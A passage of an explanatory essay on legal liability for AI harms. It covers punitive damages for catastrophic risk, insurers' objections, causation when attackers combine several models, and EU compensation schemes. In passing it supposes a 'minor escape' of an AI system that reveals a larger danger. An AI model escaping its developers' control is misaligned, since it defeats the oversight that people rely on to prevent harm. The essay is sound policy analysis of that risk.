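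Weil's extra damages are meant to close this gap by charging for the risk while the company can still pay. After a minor escape that revealed the danger, a court might award the full €100 million. However, someone would have to estimate the 1-in-10,000 probability, and a reasonable expert could be wrong by a factor of 100. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss. If a victim lost $2 million, punitive damages would usually stay below $20 million.

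Insurers have their own objections, starting with the lack of long loss records like those they use to price fire cover. A flaw in one popular model could also affect thousands of policyholders on the same day, whereas insurers can limit their losses from any one fire by covering houses in different towns. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard policy terms that let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

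Strict liability doesn't remove the problem of causation either. The criminal who attacked the hospital may have used two companies' models and a public hacking tutorial. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1980, when women injured by the drug DES could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. The court let them recover damages from several makers in proportion to each one's market share. That made sense because the pills were chemically the same, but models differ in ability and safeguards, and the most popular one may be the least useful for hacking.

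Compulsory insurance still looks reasonable for harms that insurers could pay for, such as an attack on a single hospital. Preventing the largest harms has to depend mainly on duties that apply before release and during testing. The directive lets EU countries set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate victims when the liable company cannot pay. A levy on developers could fund such a scheme, but careful companies would pay for careless ones unless the levy depended on how well each developer tested its models.
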